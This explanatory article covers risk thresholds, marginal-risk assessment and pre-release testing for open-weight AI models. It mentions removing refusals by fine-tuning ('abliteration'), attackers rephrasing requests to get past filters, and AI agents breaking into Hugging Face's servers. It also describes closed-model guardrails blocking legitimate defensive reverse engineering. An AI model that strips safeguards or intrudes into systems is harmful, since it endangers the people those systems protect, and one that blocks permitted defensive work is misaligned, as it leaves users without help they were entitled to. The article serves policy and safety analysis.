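# Risk thresholds and documented testing for open-weight AI model releases

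## Open-weight release and why the decision is final

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. A developer who publishes them gives away a working copy of the model and cannot take it back. Someone must therefore decide before release whether the model is safe enough to publish. Developers, auditors and regulators have only recently begun to work out how to make that decision and what to record about it.

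The models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers train a network by showing it an immense number of examples and adjusting those strengths whenever its output is wrong. The final strengths are called the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing because they are ordinary computer files.

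Changing the weights also takes little computation compared with the original training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, usually far less than it was first trained on. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to draft medical notes. The same procedure can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency also comes from the weights.

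The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets people use the model through a hosted service. That service is a system that surrounds the model with filters, account controls and monitoring software. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that OpenAI built around several models, including GPT-5. An open-weight release delivers the model alone, or with filters that the recipient can switch off.

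Journalists and companies often call open-weight releases "open source", which is usually inaccurate. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. Most developers who publish weights do not release their training code or data, and some add restrictive licences, as Meta has done with its Llama models. The distinction matters less for safety, because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune the model.

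### Release channels

A model can reach its users through several release channels that fall between secrecy and full public release. The table follows the scale Bengio and colleagues use.

| Release channel | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None (fully closed) | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Use the model through an app or web page | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
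| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Public download of the weights | Run and alter the model on any suitable computer | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Public download of weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained the model | BLOOM (BigScience), with limits on use |

A developer can change or withdraw a model at any time while people reach it only through an application or a programming interface, but it loses that control once the public can download the weights. A gated download, in which the developer sends the weights only to approved applicants, falls in between, because access stays restricted only until one recipient passes the files on. Some developers widen access in stages, and DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026 provides for tiers of release.

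### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone install it.

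A developer that releases a model's weights loses the ability to monitor and control its use, as well as the ability to recall it. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can block or record it, look for patterns of abuse, check who the customer is and close the account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. If the model had been running on somebody else's hardware, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and probably wouldn't have known about the misuse. The developer also can't ensure that the output of an open-weight model is labelled. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*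 (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that a hosted service can add watermarks to text or images as it generates them, but anyone who runs the weights locally can leave them out.

A released model keeps only the safeguards its developer trained into it, chiefly the refusal of certain requests, and these offer weak protection. Hobbyists and researchers have a routine procedure, called "abliteration", for making a model stop refusing. A search for that term on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News. The count doesn't reflect how capable each model is, but it leaves little doubt that the procedure is easy. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most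 make this laborious. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards unintentionally, as Tse and colleagues note, and a flaw in a widely used model carries over into the products that other companies build on it.

Withdrawing a published model is of limited use. Hosting sites can delete it, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. But deletion will not stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy.

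Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. If a developer holds back a harmless model, the public goes without its benefits for a time but the developer can still release it, whereas publishing a dangerous model cannot be undone. This is a reason for caution when the evidence is thin, but it is not the whole argument, because delay also has drawbacks, and delaying a model too weak to do serious harm achieves nothing.

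A published model may also become more capable after its release. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in AI to training applied after the initial stage and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. Anyone who holds the weights can apply both methods, including versions invented after the developer ran its tests. An estimate of risk at release therefore has to allow for improvements that other people will make later.

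### What openness is good for

Open-weight release also has considerable benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model for flaws and check the developer's claims about it. Some safety research requires the weights, including part of the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own premises without sending data to a foreign company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026, adds that users get a dependable base that no provider can alter or discontinue. Small firms, and speakers of languages that the large companies neglect, can adapt a model they could not afford to train, which limits a few rich companies' hold on the market.

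Open-weight models can also cost less to run, although this helps attackers as much as anyone. A long simulated cyberattack of the kind AISI uses as a test cost roughly $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. AISI estimates from list prices that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The most telling case for openness comes from computer defence. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on Claude and other closed models blocked its reverse engineering because it resembled an attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face turned instead to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one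 attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a gang of extortionists can.

The industry is divided on the same point. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied within days that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The Hugging Face episode partly supports the companies, since a defender needed a model without guardrails and could get one immediately because Z.AI had published it. But closed developers could presumably have met the same need by lifting their restrictions for a verified customer,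 and the episode has no bearing on whether a much more dangerous model than GLM-5.2 should be public.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a release matters depends partly on how close open-weight models are to the frontier, meaning the most capable models available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

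The method favors open models because it counts an open model as matching an older closed one if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamplings of the test scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but notes that private testers may reach open models through outside hosts that run them badly. Four months is probably best treated as a lower bound.

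For cyberattack, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and in simulated networks where an attack has to succeed step by step. One of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of that February. In the networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but AISI gives that comparison less weight because there were only a few networks and none had active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so their true lag may be a little shorter. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer estimate of six to seven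 months for GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber ability.

When the frontier is moving fast, a model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest advances in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

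AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can monitor how people use it, and defenders can fix the weaknesses it would expose. That period ends when an open-weight model reaches the same level. A report Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026 gives an idea of what may follow. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security patches that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

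Because open models lag closed ones by only months, a release can be the first time an ability is available with nobody supervising its use. If the lag were five years, the world would mostly have adjusted to that ability already. The short lag also weakens the case for holding a model back, because a rival may publish a similar one within the year. Holding back would then have only bought time, and the value of that time depends on what defenders do with it. For both reasons, nobody can judge a release without knowing which models are already public.

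### Four areas of risk

Discussion of severe harm from AI has settled on a handful of areas, and Tse and colleagues draw their limits in four of them.

- **Cyberattack** is the use of a model to find weaknesses in computer systems and break into them, or to carry out much of an attack unaided.
- **Chemical and biological weapons** are a concern because a model might supply knowledge or troubleshooting that a would-be attacker lacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out such help to novices.
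- **Harmful manipulation** means changing what people believe or do without their full awareness, on a large scale, for instance with floods of invented news.
- **Loss of control** is the possibility that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it.

Openness does not affect all four risks equally. The first three involve people who misuse a model, and who benefit directly when safeguards and supervision disappear. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights increases the risk of loss of control, and they leave it out of their list of risks that openness aggravates, though they still count it among the outcomes they consider unacceptable. They say they will revise this assessment if the evidence changes.

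### The Seoul commitments

A few companies had already written policies on such dangers when, in May 2024, sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This made setting limits in advance a common, though voluntary, practice. The signatories promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they had chosen them, and assess how close each model came to them. They would continue developing and deploying a model only if the risk left after mitigation stayed below the threshold, and in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy it at all. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations at the Seoul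 summit also agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for help in building chemical and biological weapons.

The commitments contain no numbers. A company may express its thresholds as capabilities, as estimates of risk, or in terms of safeguards and the setting in which people will use the model. The text mentions weights only as something to protect from theft before release and has no separate provision for publishing them, even though the sixteen companies included the open-weight publishers Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The promise is arguably stricter than it looks for an open-weight publisher, because many of the mitigations that could keep a hosted model below its threshold stop working once the weights are public. Two years later Zhipu.ai, by then renamed Z.AI, co-authored the framework in which Tse and colleagues observed that nobody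 had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

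## Setting a risk threshold

The Seoul commitments let each company choose how to express its thresholds. A company can set a threshold for the harm itself, the model's abilities, or the help the model would give someone planning a particular attack. Most companies use abilities or help, because nobody can yet estimate the harm with much confidence. A publisher of open weights still needs to consider harm, since releasing the weights changes how much damage a given ability can do.

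### Limits on harm, ability and help

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm that a release may add. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which an AI system must not increase, by more than a certain number of percentage points, the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Older industries have similar limits with specific numbers. American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

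Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in such a limit. A company that commits to a number will find it harder to rationalize accepting whatever risk its finished model carries. It can divide its safety effort consistently between different dangers. It can also replace one precaution with a better one, because the limit doesn't dictate how to reduce the risk. The main drawback is that estimates of the risk from AI are still highly unreliable, and a limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Whoever picks the number must also decide how much harm a model's benefits can justify, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and what to do when both are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have a better claim than companies to make those decisions.

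A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that developers use in place of a risk threshold because they can test for it before release, whereas they can observe harm only afterwards. For example, a company might decide that any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help needs extra safeguards. But such a test doesn't measure how many people will misuse the model or how well their targets can defend themselves. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and point out that a company can build a tolerance for risk into its capability thresholds without stating it.

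The European Union's AI Act relies on a rougher proxy for risk, the amount of computation used in training. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls under stricter rules. Koessler and colleagues accept this measure as a first filter because a developer knows the figure early, but they don't accept it as grounds for a release decision.

A company can also start from an outcome, such as a small group with little training producing a known biological weapon, and judge how much its model would help. This help is called uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using the model. A threshold based on an outcome is more closely tied to real harm than one based on a test score, and the company doesn't have to estimate how often people will try to cause that harm. But it must specify how much uplift is too much, and companies have mostly used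 adjectives rather than numbers to do this.

Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the approaches. A company should first define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then make its decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. A risk model links the two by tracing how a capability could lead to harm and showing where the risk would exceed the risk threshold. Because risk estimates are so poor, they want the risk threshold to inform the capability thresholds but not determine them.

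### From one limit to two capability thresholds

A simple formula shows how the translation works and why an open model and a hosted one come out differently:

**Added risk per year = attempts per year × share of attempts not blocked × added chance of success**

An attempt is one group's effort to bring about the outcome. The developer blocks an attempt if the hosted service refuses, filters or cuts off the help the group wants. The added chance of success is how much more likely a group is to succeed if it gets the model's help.

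Suppose a developer decides that releasing a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) to the yearly probability of a particular attack, and that two groups a year will attempt it. All these numbers are invented. If the developer hosts the model and blocks 90% of attempts, the model can add up to 0.0005 to a group's chance of success without exceeding that limit, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. If the developer publishes the weights and can't block any attempts, the model can add only a tenth as much, 0.00005, for the same added risk to the public, because 2 × 1 × 0.00005 = 0.0001.

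No laboratory can test directly for "an added chance of 0.0005", so the developer has to translate the figure into abilities it can test for. For example, an attack might have five steps, and a group without the model might have a 1-in-10 chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all five would be 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.00001. A model that raises the chance at one step to 1 in 2 makes overall success five times as likely. This adds 0.00004, which is just within the open model's limit. The same help with two steps adds 0.00024, which is too much for the open model but acceptable for the hosted one. Help with three adds 0.00124, which is too much for either. The developer could therefore refuse to publish the weights of any model that helps this much with two steps, and refuse to host one that helps this much with three.

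The formula assumes that two groups a year will attempt an attack whether or not the developer releases the model. If the release prompts other groups to try, each new group's entire chance of success adds to the risk, including the chance it would have had without the model. For an easier attack that already succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a release that prompted one extra attempt every ten years would use up the whole limit (0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001), even if the model didn't help the attackers.

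### Inputs that nobody can measure well

People rarely attempt mass murder, and those who do hide their attempts. Cyberattacks are common, but records of them are incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that public registers of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, and that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did.

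The share of attempts a service blocks seems easier to measure, since a developer can send test requests and count the refusals, but real attackers rephrase refused requests and try again. If a filter independently blocks each attempt 90% of the time, more than half of attackers will get through within seven attempts. Those who do are probably more skilled than average, so blocking 90% of attempts may remove much less than 90% of the risk. Closing accounts matters because it limits how often the same person can try.

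The added chance of success is the hardest of the three to estimate. In the example, the hosted model's limit is one success in 2,000 attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that people who use the model succeed less often than that would take about 6,000 attempts with no successes. The open model's limit would take about 60,000. Researchers therefore test models on separate steps, often with exam-style questions or harmless substitutes. Jackson and colleagues regard such results as evidence that an ability exists, not as a measure of how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. They also expect the comparison with unaided attackers to become harder as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because few attackers will then work without it.

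Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps, as it has in nuclear safety and the study of terrorism. But collecting it properly takes time and money, and Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from.

Raman and colleagues recommend allowing for all this with a safety margin, the gap a developer keeps between a model's estimated risk and the level it considers unacceptable. If the developer in the example thought its estimate of the added chance could be ten times too low, it would publish the weights only if that estimate was below 0.000005. They add that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes tend to span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line, and they favour "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. A wide margin will also hold back some harmless models.

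### Thresholds now in use

Nearly all of AI companies' published safety policies contain triggers for offensive cyber abilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The wording of these triggers varies a good deal. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), and the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (July 2026). OpenAI explains its levels in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Tse and colleagues adopt the lines in the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework for open weights.

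| Source | Level | What puts a model there | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | It could amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Safeguards, including protection of the weights |
| OpenAI | Critical | It could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta | Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy |
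| Meta | High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Meta | Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and nothing can reduce that risk in the planned form of deployment | As for High, with limits on further development too |
| Framework 2.0 | Yellow line | An early-warning indicator appears | Step up safety and security measures |
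| Framework 2.0 | Red line | An unacceptable outcome | Suspend an open-weight release |

OpenAI's levels are capability thresholds, defined separately for each area. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

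Astra is the first model OpenAI has designated Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in the model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI thus created a safety margin in practice by acting on the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold 25 days before it had enough evidence to confirm it. It could investigate in stages because it had not published the weights.

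OpenAI's response to a dangerous model depends heavily on keeping the weights private. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High level for biological and chemical abilities triggers both security controls and safeguards against misuse, and protecting weights from theft makes little sense if anyone can download them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists four measures: model alignment, isolated test environments, monitoring, and safeguards that block requests. Only alignment is a property of the model itself. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, so the thresholds may change.

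Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent and describes one or more threat scenarios for each, such as a small group with low or moderate skills acquiring the ability to complete complex biological work. It then assesses how much a model would contribute to each scenario. In the first version of its framework, from February 2025, the main standard was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that it would be an "essential controlling factor" in the outcome. Version 2 replaces this with "substantially contribute", which requires only that the model be a "material factor". The older phrase now appears only in the second part of the Critical level.

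The revision makes it easier for a model to reach a threshold but makes the consequences less strict. Under the first version, Meta would not release a High model and would stop developing a Critical one. Meta can now proceed with either once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. This change helps Meta's hosted products more than its open-weight models, because Meta tests the safeguards of an open release against adversaries who can retrain the model. If the safeguards fail that test, a High rating should still prevent Meta from releasing the weights.

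Framework 2.0 sets red lines in each of the four risk areas, from cyberattack to loss of control, and yellow lines as earlier warnings. A company that hosts its model can respond to a yellow line by checking customers' identities, restricting the model's outputs and monitoring use more closely. Tse and colleagues observe that these measures all depend on the developer's control of the service. For an open-weight model, the gap between yellow and red therefore offers much less protection than it seems to, and the safety margin must come from elsewhere.

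### Four dimensions of an open release

Tse and colleagues propose to set that margin by considering four dimensions together. They correspond roughly to the parts of the formula.

- **Deployment environment** is the setting in which people use the model, including any oversight. A hosted service imposes the same rules on everyone. A downloaded model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private house, under different laws and often with no oversight at all, so the share of attempts not blocked rises.
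- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever might set off the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools for bypassing safeguards, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. This affects the number of attempts and the skill behind them.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without further safeguards, especially at the steps that most often defeat an attacker. It largely determines the added chance of success. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning, not the behaviour of the model as released.
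- **Societal resilience** is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. Better computer security or compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA make attacks less likely to succeed, and preparedness can limit the damage when they do.

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates. The release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb, which depends on its resilience, so the same model might be too dangerous one year and acceptable a few years later. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Publishing the weights gives all four kinds of actor access to the model at once, and a professional team can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have removed them themselves.

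In the worked example, the risk threshold is the same for open and closed models, and only the capability threshold differs. In one passage, however, they write that closed models can tolerate higher "risk thresholds". Taken literally, this would mean that the public should accept more harm from closed models than from open ones, which can't be what they intend.

### Whether open weights need a lower capability threshold

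The example supports the conclusion, but how much lower the open threshold should be depends heavily on how well the hosted service blocks attackers. If it blocks 99% of attempts, the hosted model can be allowed to give a hundred times as much help as the open one. Meta's illustration of what it would accept is refusals or safe answers to at least 80% of requests in BioTIER, a test of information that could support the development of biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round refusals. If a hosted service blocked only 40% of real attempts, its model could add no more than about 0.00008 to the chance of success, less than twice the open model's limit.

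The true gap is probably wider, because a hosted service can also close accounts and report suspicious customers. But users can override safeguards on closed models too, through fine-tuning interfaces, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. A company that claims a higher threshold because it hosts its model should show how many determined attackers it stops. A refusal rate on ordinary test questions is weak evidence of this.

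Developers also need to avoid counting the same danger twice. A model may look harmless in testing because it refuses dangerous requests, and a lower threshold allows for someone removing those refusals after release. If the developer has already removed them and trained the model to perform as well as it can on dangerous tasks, the test result accounts for that danger. A lower threshold is then justified only because the developer can no longer block misuse after release and more attackers will have access to the model. A framework that combines worst-case testing with a lower threshold should state which dangers each one covers, or it may hold models back unnecessarily.

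The number of additional attackers is also uncertain. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This is in tension with their warning that ordinary users can download and run a version whose safeguards others have removed. Both claims may be right for models of different sizes, and a developer could use a lower threshold for a small model that runs on a laptop than for an equally capable one that needs a rack of specialised chips. The difference would shrink as hardware became cheaper or if outside companies rented out access to the version without safeguards.

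Tse and colleagues argue that a common effort to find threats might make society resilient enough for developers of open models to raise their capability thresholds over time. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't provide vaccines or hospital beds as quickly. Tse and colleagues would also judge a release by the resilience of the society that receives it, but a public download reaches every society at once, including the least prepared.

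The best argument for a lower threshold may be that publication is permanent, which the formula does not capture. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the added risk comes to about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, and the developer cannot end it early. This argument applies even if hosted guardrails turn out to be poor.

Tse and colleagues are therefore probably right that the threshold should be lower, at least for a model that offers abilities not yet public. If equally capable models are already available for download, the added chance of success may be close to zero, and lowering the threshold would make little difference. They do not say how much lower it should be. They recommend an overall judgement of the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, so two careful assessors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about releasing it.

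### Vague terms and attempts to quantify them

Most published thresholds have the same problem. Jackson and colleagues object that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a "material factor", which is unlikely to help an auditor decide what counts as substantial. OpenAI states no minimum for "amplify" either. A company under commercial pressure can interpret such words in its own favor without clearly breaking its own rules.

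Raman and colleagues suggest defining "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparison with an appropriate base case. This makes the terms more definite, but the result depends on the base case chosen. Meta's framework, for example, includes an outcome only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI, yet the control group in Meta's uplift studies may use existing AI models. As those models improve, a new model will appear to add less danger, even while the total danger grows.

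Meta describes its tests more precisely. In cybersecurity it begins with simple hacking exercises, where a model must break into a single machine or solve a self-contained puzzle, with ten tries at each. If the model succeeds on less than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. At 75% or more in any category, the provisional rating is High, and Meta holds back that deployment until it has tested the model on harder tasks. The High rating becomes final if, for example, the model takes over a realistic company network from start to finish, within ten tries, without setting off any of the standard alarms.

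An outsider could check whether Meta had followed these rules. The 75% cut-off is more cautious than it looks, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving each exercise on a single try would reach it if given ten tries. But Meta does not derive the figure from any estimate of harm, so nobody can tell whether a model that scores 74% is safe.

Jackson and colleagues describe a method, developed by Murray and others, for using a model's test scores to estimate expected damage. It breaks an attack into steps and estimates how often attacks are attempted, the chance of completing each step and the resulting damage. The baseline estimates come from historical data. Experts then judge how a model's scores on particular tests would change each estimate, and a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. This gives a range for the expected damage per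 year instead of a single figure. When researchers applied the method to cyberattacks, they assumed AI could increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they studied, though the reasons varied by scenario.

A second proposal, led by Jackson, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can include the defender's precautions as well as the attacker's abilities, and researchers can update it when new evidence arrives. The aim is to turn a threshold into a probability that would trigger a fixed response, such as a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. However, standard networks cannot represent loops, such as attackers adapting to defences that were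 a response to earlier attacks. They also grow quickly, since an event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities, most of which experts would have to guess.

Both methods make assumptions visible, so critics can challenge a particular estimate instead of a vague adjective. Both still require judgement, because experts have to translate test scores into chances of success with little real-world evidence to correct them. California's law on advanced AI quantifies severity but not the acceptable probability. It defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

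## Comparing a model with those already available

The formula for added risk depends on how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success. Estimating that improvement requires knowing what the attacker could do without the model. Instructions for breaking into a computer, for example, add little danger if a free model already gives the same instructions. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Developers estimate it by comparing the candidate with a chosen group of existing models, called a reference set, and the choice of models can determine the result.

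### Marginal risk step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technologies such as web search. It proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists the steps briefly.

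1. **Name the threat.** A criminal gang with some programming skill studies a newly published security patch, works out which flaw it repairs, and attacks people who haven't installed it yet.
2. **Estimate the risk without the open model.** Skilled people can already do this by comparing the program's code before and after the patch, so the assessor needs to know how many gangs have such people and how long the work takes them.
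3. **Examine the existing defences.** Many browsers update themselves, which leaves the gang only a short time to act.
4. **Find evidence of what the new weights add.** One team of testers attempts the attack with the candidate model and another with everything else a gang could use today.
5. **Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Browser makers might deliver patches to users sooner after publishing them, for instance.
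6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The testers may be more skilled than a typical gang, or may have given up sooner.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed past research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons. Most of the studies had not gone through all of these steps and did not establish the marginal risk. A study might show that a model gives accurate advice about a pathogen, for example, without checking whether a search engine gives the same advice. Kapoor and colleagues think the debate had been so heated because researchers were working on different steps, with different assumptions, and treating the results as answers to the same question.

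The method also helped Kapoor and colleagues explain why some marginal risks were low. One was the risk from using models to find software flaws automatically, where experience with earlier technology gave some evidence. But they were writing in February 2024, about models such as Llama 2. Epoch AI's researchers have since built working Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3, so an assessor would now have to redo at least the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues noted that marginal risk would change as models and defences did.

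The six steps do not specify how much marginal risk is acceptable. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out that the framework sets no exact criteria for assessment. Two people could complete every step, agree on the marginal risk and still disagree about whether to release the model, so a developer also needs a risk threshold.

### How the reference set changes the answer

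Suppose a group planning an attack would have an 80 in a million chance of success with a candidate model, and the developer will accept an added chance of at most 50 in a million, the open model's limit in the earlier worked example. The table compares the candidate with four possible baselines, again with invented numbers.

| What the group would otherwise use | Successes per million attempts | Added by the candidate |
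|---|---|---|
| Web search and older software | 10 | 70 |
| The strongest open-weight model | 40 | 40 |
| The strongest closed model, with its guardrails | 45 | 35 |
| The strongest closed model, if it had no guardrails | 90 | Nothing |

The candidate model exceeds the risk threshold only when the developer compares it with web search. Compared with a closed model without guardrails, it looks like a worse tool that no attacker would choose.

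Attackers will presumably use the best tool they can get, so the marginal risk of this release is 35 in a million. The comparison with web search measures the combined risk added by this model and all the AI models published before it. That figure matters too, but a developer who reports it as the effect of a single release will exaggerate.

The last row is the most likely to mislead, because a closed model's raw ability is a poor baseline if its safeguards keep attackers from using it. In the Hugging Face investigation, such safeguards blocked even legitimate reverse engineering. An open-weight model with the same ability would have given attackers something they didn't have, even though the two models' test scores would have been the same. But safeguards also fail, so the fair baseline is what a determined attacker can get from the hosted service before the developer closes the account.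 Testers can estimate this by attempting the harmful task through the public service, using common methods of getting around refusals.

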